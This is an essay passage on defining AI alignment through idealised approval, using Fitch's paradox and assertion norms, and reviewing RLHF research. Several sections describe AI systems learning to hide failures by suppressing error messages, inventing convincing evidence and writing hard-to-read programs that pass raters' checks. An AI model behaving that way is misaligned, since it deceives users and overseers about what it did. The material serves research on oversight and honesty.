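Dummett's restriction to *basic* statements, those with no simpler statements as parts, goes much further. He proposed it in a note called "Victor's Error" (2001), on behalf of an imaginary anti-realist, Victor, who had applied the principle to every statement. The truth of a compound statement then depends on the truth of its parts. If P is basic, "P, and no one ever knows that P" is true when someone could have known that P but no one ever does. Dummett accepted that no one could know the whole statement, and remarked that this was exactly the kind of situation Victor wanted to allow for.

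Tennant objected that Dummett's restriction concedes too much. In arithmetic, the basic statements are ones like "7 + 5 = 12", which anyone can check. A classical mathematician can agree that every basic truth is knowable and still assume that Goldbach's conjecture, which is not basic, is either true or false. The restriction therefore leaves Dummett without his main argument against that assumption.

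A developer who defines alignment has less to lose, since she is not trying to reform logic. Her evaluators could approve P on its own, and she could check the records to see whether anyone had approved it. This is like checking a long answer claim by claim, which is sensible, but it changes the definition. The compound output would count as aligned because its parts had passed separate checks, although no evaluator could approve it as a whole.

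Fan proposes a different restriction, on what "every truth" covers. He limits it to propositions that a mind with finite capacities could hold steadily as a candidate for knowledge, and argues that the conjunction of two such propositions need not be one itself. He gives a formal model in which each truth of this kind could be known, although some are not. This deals with Fitch's paradox and also with Humberstone's, which Dummett's proposal was not designed to address. Still, it would be strange to deny that an AI's two-part report makes a claim just because no evaluator could take it in at once.

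### Knowing about a situation from outside it

In her 1985 reply, Dorothy Edgington distinguished knowing something *in* a situation from knowing something *about* it. Someone standing behind a table of card players may see that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows this, a combination no player could know. Edgington therefore proposed that if something is actually true, there is a possible situation in which someone knows that it is *actually* true. In our example, a possible observer could know that in the actual course of events, where she was absent, Socrates sneezed and no one ever knew.

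Williamson objected that such an observer could not think about our world in particular. If she said "actually", she would be talking about her own world. Edgington later answered that the observer can share the relevant causal history with us until her situation departs from ours.

This reply suits idealised approval better than a general theory of truth, because the definition of alignment can specify which situation the evaluator judges. The evaluator can be hypothetical, like Christiano's Hugh, so we could give her a record of what happened without her and ask whether the claim was true in that situation. She could then approve "P, and no one ever approved P", taking "no one" to mean no one in the recorded situation.

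Claims about the future are harder. If her history matches ours only until she steps in, she knows our past but has to judge what would have happened afterwards without her. She will often have good evidence for this, but it is a claim of the same kind as the one about the father.

### When evaluation changes the fact

The flaw in Putnam's definition of truth, which Wright tried to repair, also affects any definition of alignment as what an evaluator would approve if she looked. Robert Shope described the general mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). It is to explain a fact by what would happen if some condition held, while overlooking that the condition might change the fact. Shope found this mistake in the work of several well-known philosophers, including in John Rawls's definition of "good".

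Suppose an AI writes in a log, "No one will ever review this message", and this is true because the company deletes unread logs after a month. If an evaluator did review the message, it would be false, and the evaluator would see that. So if an aligned output is defined as one that an evaluator would approve on review, this true report is misaligned. The definition also counts some false reports as aligned. "Someone has reviewed this message" is false of an unread message, but anyone who reviewed it would rightly approve it.

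It matters here whether the definition requires that an evaluator *would* approve the message if she reviewed it, or only that she *can* approve its claim. An engineer who reads the deletion schedule and never opens the log can approve the claim that no one will ever review the message, and the claim stays true. But she cannot approve "P, and no evaluator ever approves P" without making it false.

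Fitch became interested in the proof because of a definition of this kind. He wanted to say, roughly, that something is valuable to a person if there is a truth such that she would desire the thing if she knew that truth. If no one could know the truth, the condition is impossible. On a common reading, anything would follow from an impossible condition, so everything would be valuable to everyone. Fitch avoided this by allowing only truths that people could know. A definition of alignment that appeals to an evaluator who knows every relevant truth needs a similar limit.

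Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, argue that the conditional fallacy is fatal to theories on which a claim is true if and only if people would believe it in ideal conditions. Their argument uses the claim that conditions are ideal for judging some statement or other. Whenever conditions are ideal for judging this claim, it is true, so by the theory people believe it. In every possible situation, then, people would believe the claim if conditions were ideal for judging it. By the theory again, the claim is true in every possible situation, so there could not be a universe without someone in it to judge things. The argument does not rely on classical logic, so switching to intuitionistic logic does not avoid it. Moretti, in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, replies that the argument depends on a controversial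 reading of statements about what would happen, and that the anti-realist need not accept this reading.

The same reasoning is less of a problem for a definition of alignment, because that definition identifies approval with alignment, not with truth. The reasoning implies that the output "someone is in a position to evaluate something" counts as aligned even in a world without evaluators. This is a bad result, since the output is false in that world, but it doesn't imply that evaluators exist in every possible world.

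Wright's repair implies that if someone reviewed the message, it would then be aligned if and only if she approved it. It does not settle whether the message is aligned when nobody reviews it, and most outputs are never reviewed. We can apply the hypothetical verdict to an unreviewed report about a diamond, since reading the report does not move the diamond. We cannot do this for a report about its own review, because reviewing it can change the facts it describes, so it is better to ask the evaluator to judge the situation as it was without her.

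### How much harm does this do?

The Church–Fitch argument refutes the principle that every true claim could be approved by some evaluator, if we keep classical logic and assume that evaluators are aware of their own verdicts. Every truth that no one ever approves gives rise to another that no one *could* approve, so the principle has many exceptions. But they all have the same peculiar form, and few people would want an AI to produce one.

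Reports about oversight are the practical exception. An AI may have good reason to state whether anyone monitors a channel, reads a log or checks a result, and reviewing that statement can make it false. Developers can handle this by recording what was true when the AI wrote the statement, or by using an evaluator who can establish the facts without changing them.

A defender of approval could also narrow the principle in a reasoned way, claiming only that some evaluator could approve any true claim whose truth does not depend on whether anyone evaluates or approves it. This excludes Fitch's sentence, the unread message and Williamson's two claims about his books. It still covers the looped camera, the unreadable sensors and Socrates' sneeze, and the proof gives no reason to think that no evaluator could approve the truth in those cases.

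The claim about the father also falls under the narrower principle, and Fitch's proof does not settle it. The proof assumes a truth that no one knows. A realist may think there is such a truth about what the father would have chosen, but the anti-realist has not granted this, and the logic of "and" and "knows" cannot show that she should. Tennant makes a similar point about his own restriction. The proof shows at most that some truths are unknowable because of their logical form, but realists and anti-realists disagree about whether a truth can be unknowable because of its subject.

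## What does training on approval do when the judge cannot see the facts?

Fitch's proof concerns what even the best-placed evaluator could approve. But developers train AI systems on the approval of particular people, who often see only part of what the system did. For example, a user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages the chatbot read before writing it.

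*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the judge cannot see all the facts, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward a system for hiding its failures and for wasting effort on proving its successes.

### True return and apparent return

In their model, an AI system passes through a sequence of states, *s*. Each state has a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the run's *return*, G(s). The return measures how good the run was by the judge's values, even if she did not see all of it.

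The judge compares runs in pairs. If she sees everything, she prefers run *s* to run *s′* with probability σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))). The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half, and β sets how reliably she picks the better run. A developer with enough data can infer the differences in return from how often she chooses each run. This determines G except for a constant, which does not matter because adding the same amount to every run's return does not change which run is best.

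Now suppose that she sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Several runs could have produced the same log, so she needs a belief, B(s | o), which is the probability she gives to each run *s* when she sees the observation *o*. She scores the log by averaging the returns of the runs that might lie behind it. A developer who assumes that she saw everything will credit this average to the run that actually took place. He therefore infers

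G_obs(s) = the sum, over all runs s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Suppose an AI installs a program for a user. Success is worth +1 to her, and a failure that the AI hides is worth −1. Both leave a clean log. She believes with probability 0.9 that a clean log means success, so she scores it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A failure that leaves the error message in the log is worth −0.5, because she at least learns that she has to try again.

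| What happened | What the judge sees | True return, G | Inferred return, G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Clean log | +1 | 0.8 |
| Hidden failure | Clean log | −1 | 0.8 |
| Visible failure | Error message | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An AI that leaves its errors visible has an average true return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, and an AI that hides them has an average of 0, so the user is better off with visible errors. But the inferred averages are 0.15 for the first AI and 0.8 for the second, so training will produce the AI that hides its errors.

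More suspicion would not help her much. If she thinks a clean log has a probability *q* of being a success, she scores it 2*q* − 1. She gives an error message −0.5, so she rewards hiding errors whenever *q* is above 0.25. She would do so even if she correctly believed that only half of the clean logs from an error-hiding AI were successes.

If she knew which kind of AI had produced each log, she would score clean logs from the open AI at 1 and those from the secretive one at 0, and her average scores would match the true values of 0.25 and 0. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, a judge who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about its environment gives feedback that is right on average, even if she observes nothing. They call this case unrealistic, since someone who already knew how the system behaved would not need to learn it from logs.

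### Inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error as the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is 0 if there is no such excess. In the example, the judge overestimates a hidden failure by 1.8 and underestimates a success by 0.2.

A policy, meaning a system's rule for choosing actions, shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if the judge overestimates it more on average and also rates it higher. The AI that hides errors meets both conditions relative to the AI that shows them. Its average overestimation error is 0.9 rather than 0, and its apparent return is 0.8 rather than 0.15. The definition doesn't require any intent, only a learned habit that makes the judge overestimate the AI.

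*Overjustification* is the opposite fault. A policy shows it if the policy is worse for the judge than the alternative, but she underestimates it less. Suppose that the AI always succeeds, but the judge believes with probability only 0.2 that a clean log means success. She scores its clean logs −0.6. If the AI adds a long proof that the installation worked, and reading it lowers her return by 0.3, the true return falls from 1 to 0.7, but her score rises from −0.6 to 0.7. Training will therefore produce the AI that writes the proofs. With these numbers, this happens whenever her belief in success is below 0.85. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting justifying last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

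They prove that these are the only two ways training can go wrong in their model, provided that each state always produces the same observation. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. If training selects a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that maximizes J but not J_obs.

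For any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so the judge must overestimate the selected policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

### What knowing the judge's beliefs restores

A developer who knew what the judge believed could interpret her feedback better. He would treat her score of 0.8 as an average of the value of success, weighted 0.9, and the value of hidden failure, weighted 0.1, rather than as the value of the run that took place.

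Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much this tells him. A return function G̃ fits all of the judge's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to a set they call the *ambiguity*, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The part ker **B** contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under each of the judge's beliefs, so that it never affects what she chooses. The part im **Γ** contains the return functions that one can get by assigning rewards to states. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, just as it does for a judge who sees everything.

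In the example, a judge who valued success at 0 and hidden failure at +8 would also score a clean log 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Her feedback would be the same as the real judge's, so the developer could not tell the two judges apart, however much feedback he collected. If he guessed wrong, he would train an AI to fail and hide its failures.

The developer could rule out the wrong judge if he had another way to learn how the real judge values a hidden failure. Suppose she sometimes finds out later that an installation failed without an error message, and scores those runs −1. He can then work out that success is worth (0.8 + 0.1) / 0.9 = 1. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, a slight error in the beliefs assumed for the judge leads to only a slight error in the inferred return.

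Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge in two tasks. In both, an AI works through a computer's command line and the judge sees only the log. In one task, the AI installs graphics card drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them, either normally or with a command that suppresses error messages. In the other, it installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on. By default, NumPy installs silently if all goes well, but the AI can request a long log that the judge would rather not read. They compared standard training with training that took the judge's beliefs into account.

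| Task and chance that the optional installation succeeds | What the judge believes when the log does not mention it | Standard training | Training that models her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that the AI hid a failure | Tries, and hides any errors | Same, not the best policy |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that the AI hid a failure | Tries with errors visible | Stops after the drivers, the best policy |
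| NumPy, 50% | 90% that it installed silently | Skips NumPy | Installs it silently, the best policy |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that it installed silently | Installs it with the long log | Installs it silently, the best policy |

Standard training missed the best policy in all four cases, and modelling the judge's beliefs recovered it in three. The second row shows overjustification. The installation is so unlikely to work that the AI should not attempt it, but a suspicious judge will assume that an AI with nothing to report has hidden a failure. The AI therefore attempts the installation anyway, where the judge can see it.

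The evidence for the remedy is weaker than three successes out of four suggest. The ambiguity vanishes in the NumPy task but not in the CUDA task, and Lang and colleagues attribute their success in the second row to luck. They also describe a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback produce even worse policies than standard training. Finally, their developer knew the judge's beliefs exactly because the researchers had written them, whereas nobody has a table of what a real rater believes about every run that could have produced a log.

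In the CUDA task, with the penalties in the table, if the installation is worth attempting, standard training rewards hiding failures unless the judge thinks a missing message is at least 83% likely to mean a hidden failure. A visible failure always loses the AI 5 points, while a missing message loses it 6 points multiplied by that probability.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, tried to make the idea more realistic. People do not assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, so the revised model describes a judge's belief by the features she thinks a run has, such as whether a robot grasped the ball. The developer can then attribute her approval to the grasp she thought she saw. This works completely if her beliefs about different observations together cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest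 using AI models to estimate what judges believe but have not tested this.

Their version also covers a judge who sees everything but doesn't understand it. If the output is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, she can see all of it but may still mistake a wrong proof for a correct one. The vault with the unreadable sensors poses the same problem.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

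Researchers had seen such mistakes before anyone formalised them. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved it because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to make these errors, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

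Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of ordinary training on language models doing two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained the models with feedback intended to resemble human judgement, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

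Approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points when feedback came from a general model of people's preferences, and by 6.0 points when it came from a model trained for this task. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, but the proportion of correct outputs hardly changed in any of these cases. Wen and colleagues also measured how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. This rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general preference model, from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that judges tend to run.

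For about a year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was the standard evidence that training on approval teaches systems to mislead, but a 2026 critique has weakened it considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the passages. It received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. The system being trained rarely got enough of the passage either, because the code cut each one after 482 tokens, and in about 86–88% of cases the part it kept did not contain the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the system ended up giving the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

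They then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, the question-answering task with the general preference model. This time they supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the system learned little, and they did not find the pattern they were looking for, in which accuracy falls as reward rises. So the original result depended on more than the missing text.

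Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argued that real raters lack time to check long documents, so a reward model without the passage is a realistic stand-in for them, and that many companies shorten texts to save computing power. The first point is reasonable, but it does not explain why the system itself should be unable to read the passage. A commenter on the forum objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice, and that others had cited it on that understanding.

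The critique does not overturn the finding that people in the study accepted more wrong answers after the system was trained, though nobody has repeated that part. But the system could seldom have found the right answer, so the study does not establish that ordinary training makes systems misleading when they are able to answer correctly. The programming result is less affected, but the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length in a way that may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how large the effect is in practice.

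The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to claims whose facts are hidden from both the judge and the AI. Neither the system nor the reward model could find out what the passage said, and the training rewarded confident arguments. The system ended up making a fixed guess and supporting it with made-up quotations.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests more directly what happens when the AI itself lacks the facts. It compares how often an assistant made an explicitly positive claim about a feature when it had information that the claim was false and when it had no information either way. Before RLHF, the assistant did so 11.8% of the time in the first case and 20.9% in the second. RLHF increased both rates, and the increase was substantially greater when the assistant had no information. The paper classes all these claims as deceptive, but that label fits claims the assistant had evidence against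 better than claims it had no evidence about, which might turn out to be true.

### A probe with three answers

If training teaches a system to sound sure when it has no information, a developer might look inside the system for signs that it lacks the information. Most probes for truthfulness cannot find such signs, because their designers trained them to classify every statement as true or false.

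Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They tested it on 16 openly available models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using simple statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. They took the true and false statements from reference databases. For the "neither" statements, they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that the models could not have learned anything about them.

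Probes with only two categories often classified the made-up statements as true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers adapted them to allow for uncertainty. The new probe was much better at separating true, false and made-up statements, and it kept more of its accuracy on topics it had not been trained on. The results also showed that the models do not represent "true" and "false" as opposite ends of one scale. Pushing a model's internal activity in the "true" direction made it more likely to complete a statement correctly, relative to random alternatives, so this direction has some effect on what the model writes.

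Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement φ "true" for a model if the model's internal knowledge gives φ a probability above a certain threshold, "false" if it gives not-φ a probability above a threshold, and "neither" if both probabilities fall short. "Neither" therefore means that the model has too little support for an answer, not that the statement lacks a truth value, and the label can differ from one model to the next. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it counts as "neither" for a model that has never come across Bissau.

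The made-up statements are not clear examples of truth-value gaps either. By the reasoning Dummett applied to the present King of France, a statement about a city that does not exist is false. An intuitionist can accept the whole study without changing her logic, because a model can support neither φ nor not-φ just as she asserts neither Goldbach's conjecture nor its negation.

Such a probe might detect that an AI has no grounds for saying that the father "would have refused the operation", but nobody has tried it on sentences of that kind. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deliberately used only statements with "an unambiguous, verifiable truth value", apart from the invented ones, and they warn that invented names may not represent the other ways a model can lack knowledge. If a model was trained on thousands of accounts of men refusing surgery, it could have strong support for the sentence from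 what such men usually do, and the probe would then label it "true".

### The answer key

All of these studies depend on an answer key. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took theirs from databases of places, medicines and words. Lang and colleagues wrote the true returns into their simulations. Even in the flawed training runs, where neither the system nor the reward model had the relevant part of the passage, the researchers had the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues could therefore tell that the system was guessing.

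Three to five readers with no time limit set the answer key for the question-answering task, so the study compared the approval of hurried readers with that of careful ones. In the report's terms, it measured actual approval against a modest version of idealised approval. Careful readers' approval is a good substitute for the truth when anyone can read the passage in question, since careful readers rarely get such questions wrong. It would not be a good substitute if the careful readers had nothing more to read than the hurried ones.

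An experimenter can make an answer key for the looped camera and the unreadable sensors by staging the thefts herself. For Socrates' sneeze, she would have to use other sleepers whom someone had watched instead. In each case, she can measure how far a judge's approval strays from the facts because she or another observer can see them.

Applying the model of Lang and colleagues to the father is an extrapolation, and it fails when an experimenter would need to look up the answer. Suppose the AI says he would have refused, and the family believes this with probability 0.9. If a true sentence is worth +1 to them and a false one −1, they will score the AI's sentence 0.8. If he would have refused, they have underestimated it by 0.2. If he would have agreed, they have overestimated it by 1.8, and an AI that learns from their approval to say such things is inflating its performance. Nobody can find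 out which error the family made, so no experiment could include the sentence among its results.

The developer cannot use the method that worked for hidden failures, either, because it relied on some of them coming to light.

The model also assumes that the error is one size or the other. It gives every run a definite return, and the judge divides a probability of 1 among the runs that might have happened. If the facts about a run include what the father would have chosen, then in each run he either would have refused or would not have. A realist who accepts bivalence can agree, but an anti-realist will object that we may not assume that the family's error is either 0.2 or 1.8.

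## Can an output be judged when the truth of its claim cannot?

The family may never learn whether the AI was right about their father, but they can still ask what evidence it had. It had none about his choice, and we can fault a speaker for making a claim without grounds even without knowing whether the claim is true.

Whether a claim is true, whether the AI was entitled to make it, and whether the output is aligned are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Someone who guesses correctly that a stranger is called Margaret says something true that she had no right to assert. A careful doctor can have excellent grounds for a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. An AI that tells a burglar when the guard takes his break may be right and well informed, but its answer is still misaligned. Philosophers use the word *warrant* for the grounds that entitle a speaker to assert a claim.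 If an evaluator's approval depends on warrant, she can reach a definite verdict on the AI's sentence even if she may not assume that the sentence is either true or false.

### When may someone assert a claim?

In *Knowing and asserting* (1996), Williamson looked for the rules that make assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make a game chess. He arrived at the knowledge norm, which says that one must assert a claim only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for it. We may ask someone who asserts something "How do you know?", although she never said that she knew. If she has no answer, she usually retreats to a weaker claim, such as "I think so" or "probably". It sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", although both halves could be true. Many people also think it wrong to say flatly, before a lottery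 draw, that a particular ticket will lose. Its chance of losing may be 99.9999%, but nobody knows that it will lose.

In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Lackey rejected the knowledge norm in favour of a weaker one, on which a speaker should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for her to believe it. One of her examples is Stella, a devout schoolteacher whose faith prevents her from believing in evolution, but who teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Stella asserts something she does not believe, and therefore does not know, but she seems to do nothing wrong.

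Willard-Kyle argues in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion* that a speaker should assert a claim only if she is in a position to know it, which means roughly that someone with the same evidence could know it without further inquiry. A hypochondriac whose tests are all clear is in a position to know that he does not have flu, even if he cannot bring himself to believe it.

These philosophers were writing about people, so applying their rules to AI is an extrapolation. Lackey's and Willard-Kyle's rules are easier to apply than the others because an evaluator can ask what the evidence available to the system supports without deciding whether the system believes anything, which is unclear.

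The AI's sentence about the father breaks all three rules. The AI does not know that he would have refused, it is not reasonable to believe this without evidence, and no one else with the same information could know it. We have a reason to object even under a rule that requires only truth, which the philosopher Matthew Weiner has defended. We could never find out whether the AI had broken that rule, but anyone who must assert only truths has to look for evidence before speaking, and the AI had none.

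The rules can disagree when the evidence is statistical. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 men with the father's illness accepted the operation. Lackey's norm would probably permit the AI to say "He would have agreed". Someone who accepts the knowledge norm because of the lottery case will reply that these odds do not amount to knowledge about this man, and that the AI should report the odds instead. Lackey has to explain why, if a speaker is entitled to say that the lottery ticket will lose, it sounds wrong to say so.

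### Rules about confidence

*Truthful AI* offers a similar rule for questions that evaluators do not know how to settle, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment. Informed people disagree about this without making obvious errors. Evaluators could leave the question open and still count an overconfident statement on either side as negligent, while allowing any statement that expresses enough doubt.

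Comparing the statement with what other AI systems say in the same situation could establish negligence. If nearly all of them would answer "I don't know" when a family asks about a father like this one, a system that says he would have refused is negligent.

Attaching a probability to a claim does not always make it modest. *Truthful AI* imagines an AI that has considered all the evidence and says that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. The AI is expressing uncertainty about whether God exists, but not about the 72% figure. Similarly, "There is exactly a 30% chance that your father would have refused" suggests that further evidence would hardly change the estimate.

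*Truthful AI* also explains why it would not be enough to require a system to be honest, in the sense of asserting only what it believes. A system that had somehow come to believe that the father would have refused could say so and still be honest. Worse, if training rewards both honesty and stating a convenient falsehood, the system may learn to believe the falsehood.

The 2024 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for most questions, but in the father's case nobody can tell whether "He would have refused" belongs at the top or the bottom, and only "no answer" has a definite place. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks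 them to acknowledge when they are uncertain or don't know, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. That rule is easier to apply in the father's case, because the AI can be overconfident whatever he would have done.

### No certificate, no verdict

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes subjects, where an AI's output can affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal position. On these subjects, an AI may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". Jülich took the idea from Brouwer, who held that a mathematician must be able to produce a number with some property, or have a method for producing one, before asserting that such a number exists.

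Jülich holds machines to a higher standard than people because journalists and experts usually speak under their own names and can be held to account afterwards. It may be unclear who has to answer for a chatbot's verdict, so he wants its grounds to be open to inspection when the chatbot gives it. A good track record is not enough, because it gives someone who doubts a particular answer nothing specific to challenge.

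His main example is a fictional chatbot called Tooth Social. A citizen asks it whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt in awarding oil leases. The standard it must apply has four conditions: the secretary held office, he awarded the leases on unusually favourable terms, he received a payment worth at least $500,000, and he received it in exchange for the leases. At first, the records show only that he held office and awarded the leases. The best valuation puts the payment between $300,000 and $800,000, so it may or may not have reached the threshold. The chatbot replies that it is not entitled to say either that he was seriously corrupt or that he was not, and it lists what is missing.

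Later, a congressional committee publishes sworn testimony and subpoenaed documents, and finds that the secretary took the money in exchange for the leases. A new valuation puts the payment between $760,000 and $840,000. Every part of the charge now has support, so the chatbot may assert it. The citizen can accept all this and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000 and why. The institution that chose the figure, not the chatbot, has to answer her.

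Denying the charge is harder to justify than making it. One well-documented bribe is enough to establish corruption, but failing to find a bribe does not rule it out, since some payments may be undiscovered. The chatbot may deny the charge only if its certificate excludes every way the charge could be true.

"Undetermined" describes what the chatbot is entitled to say, not what the secretary did. A realist can use the system and still hold that he either was or was not corrupt, and an anti-realist can use it without assuming this. Brouwer similarly distinguished open questions that a known method is sure to settle from those with no such known method, without giving either kind a third truth value. Jülich's chatbot must also say why a question is undetermined, such as missing public evidence, a conflict between two good certificates, or running out of computing time.

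A family's private question about their father might not count as high-stakes, but it would if they were deciding whether to sue the hospital for never offering him the operation. Jülich's rule would then require the answer "Undetermined" and an explanation that there is no evidence for either side.

### The price of always answering yes or no

A developer might prefer a system that always gives a definite answer. Jülich proves a short result, which he calls the design lemma, about what that would take. Suppose that a system meets two conditions for every question in its declared range:

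1. It finishes within its allotted time and resources, and it answers yes or no.
2. It backs each answer with a certificate that establishes it. A certificate for "no" must refute the claim, and not merely record that nobody has proved it.

Anyone could then settle any question in the range by asking the system and checking the certificate, so the system would be a method guaranteed to settle all of these questions. If no such method is available, no system can meet both conditions.

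Claims about what the dead would have chosen are undecidable in Dummett's sense, so we have no system that can answer yes or no to every such claim and back each answer with a certificate.

The proof is easy, but it makes the developer's choices clear. She can let the system answer without certificates. She can treat a lack of support for "yes" as support for "no", so that when nothing shows the father would have refused, the AI tells the family he would not have. She can narrow the declared range to leave out the hard questions. Or she can allow a third answer, as Jülich recommends.

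He warns that the number of "Undetermined" answers is a poor measure of quality. Tooth Social might give fewer of them because it has obtained better records, or because it has stopped accepting questions that depend on congressional findings. Auditors therefore have to check the declared range as well as the answers.

### Four replies to the family

Suppose the family asks whether their father would have refused the operation, and the AI knows from hospital records that 30% of patients with his illness who were offered it refused. The AI could say yes, say no, give an estimate with a caution, or say that nothing could settle the question. The table applies four of the standards to these replies, and the last column treats the question as high-stakes.

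| The AI's reply | Knowledge norm | Lackey's norm | *Truthful AI* | Jülich's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, he would have refused." | At fault: the AI does not know this | At fault: the evidence does not make it reasonable to believe | Negligent, because it is overconfident | Not allowed without a certificate |
| "No, he would not have refused." | At fault: the AI does not know this either | At fault: odds of 70% are too weak for a flat claim | Negligent, because it is overconfident | Not allowed without a certificate that refutes "yes" |
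| "About 30% of patients like him refused, but I can't tell what he would have done." | Acceptable if the AI knows the figure | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if the records support the figure and the reply does not work as a hidden verdict |
| "Nothing could settle this." | At fault unless the AI knows that no evidence could exist | Depends on how thoroughly someone has looked | Overconfident unless the AI can rule out further evidence | Says more than "Undetermined", and needs its own certificate |

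The third reply is the best, but its wording matters. "About 30% of patients like him refused" is a checkable claim about other people. "There is a 30% chance that he would have refused" seems to imply that there is a fact about what he would have done, which a realist will accept but an anti-realist may not. Jülich raises the more practical concern that listeners can mistake a hedged answer for a definite one. If the AI says "He probably would have agreed", the family may remember only that he would have agreed.

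"Nothing could settle this" is a strong claim about all possible evidence, though it sounds modest. A letter or a doctor's note may still turn up. An anti-realist has another reason to avoid saying this, since it may commit her to denying both that he would have refused and that he would have agreed. The AI is usually entitled to say only that it knows of nothing that settles the question, and it can help the family by telling them what sort of evidence would settle it.

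An evaluator who approves claims only if the AI had warrant for them will therefore reject "yes" and "no" and approve the cautious estimate, even if she knows nothing about the father. But the definition of alignment has to require that the AI have warrant for its claims.

### When the AI has to act

Sometimes an AI cannot decline to answer, because doing nothing is also a choice. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A would very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

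Suppose B is in fact the cure. The judgement that B is the best drug for John is *fact-relative*, because it depends on what the drugs would do, whether or not anyone can know it. The judgement that Jill ought to prescribe A is *evidence-relative*, because it depends on what she has reason to expect. The philosopher Littlejohn describes such cases as ones in which "the best option is one only a fool would choose".

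Suppose relief is worth 8, a complete cure 10 and death −1,000. Jill gives B an even chance of being the cure, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. A is worth about 8. B would be the better choice only if she were more than 99.8% sure that it was the cure.

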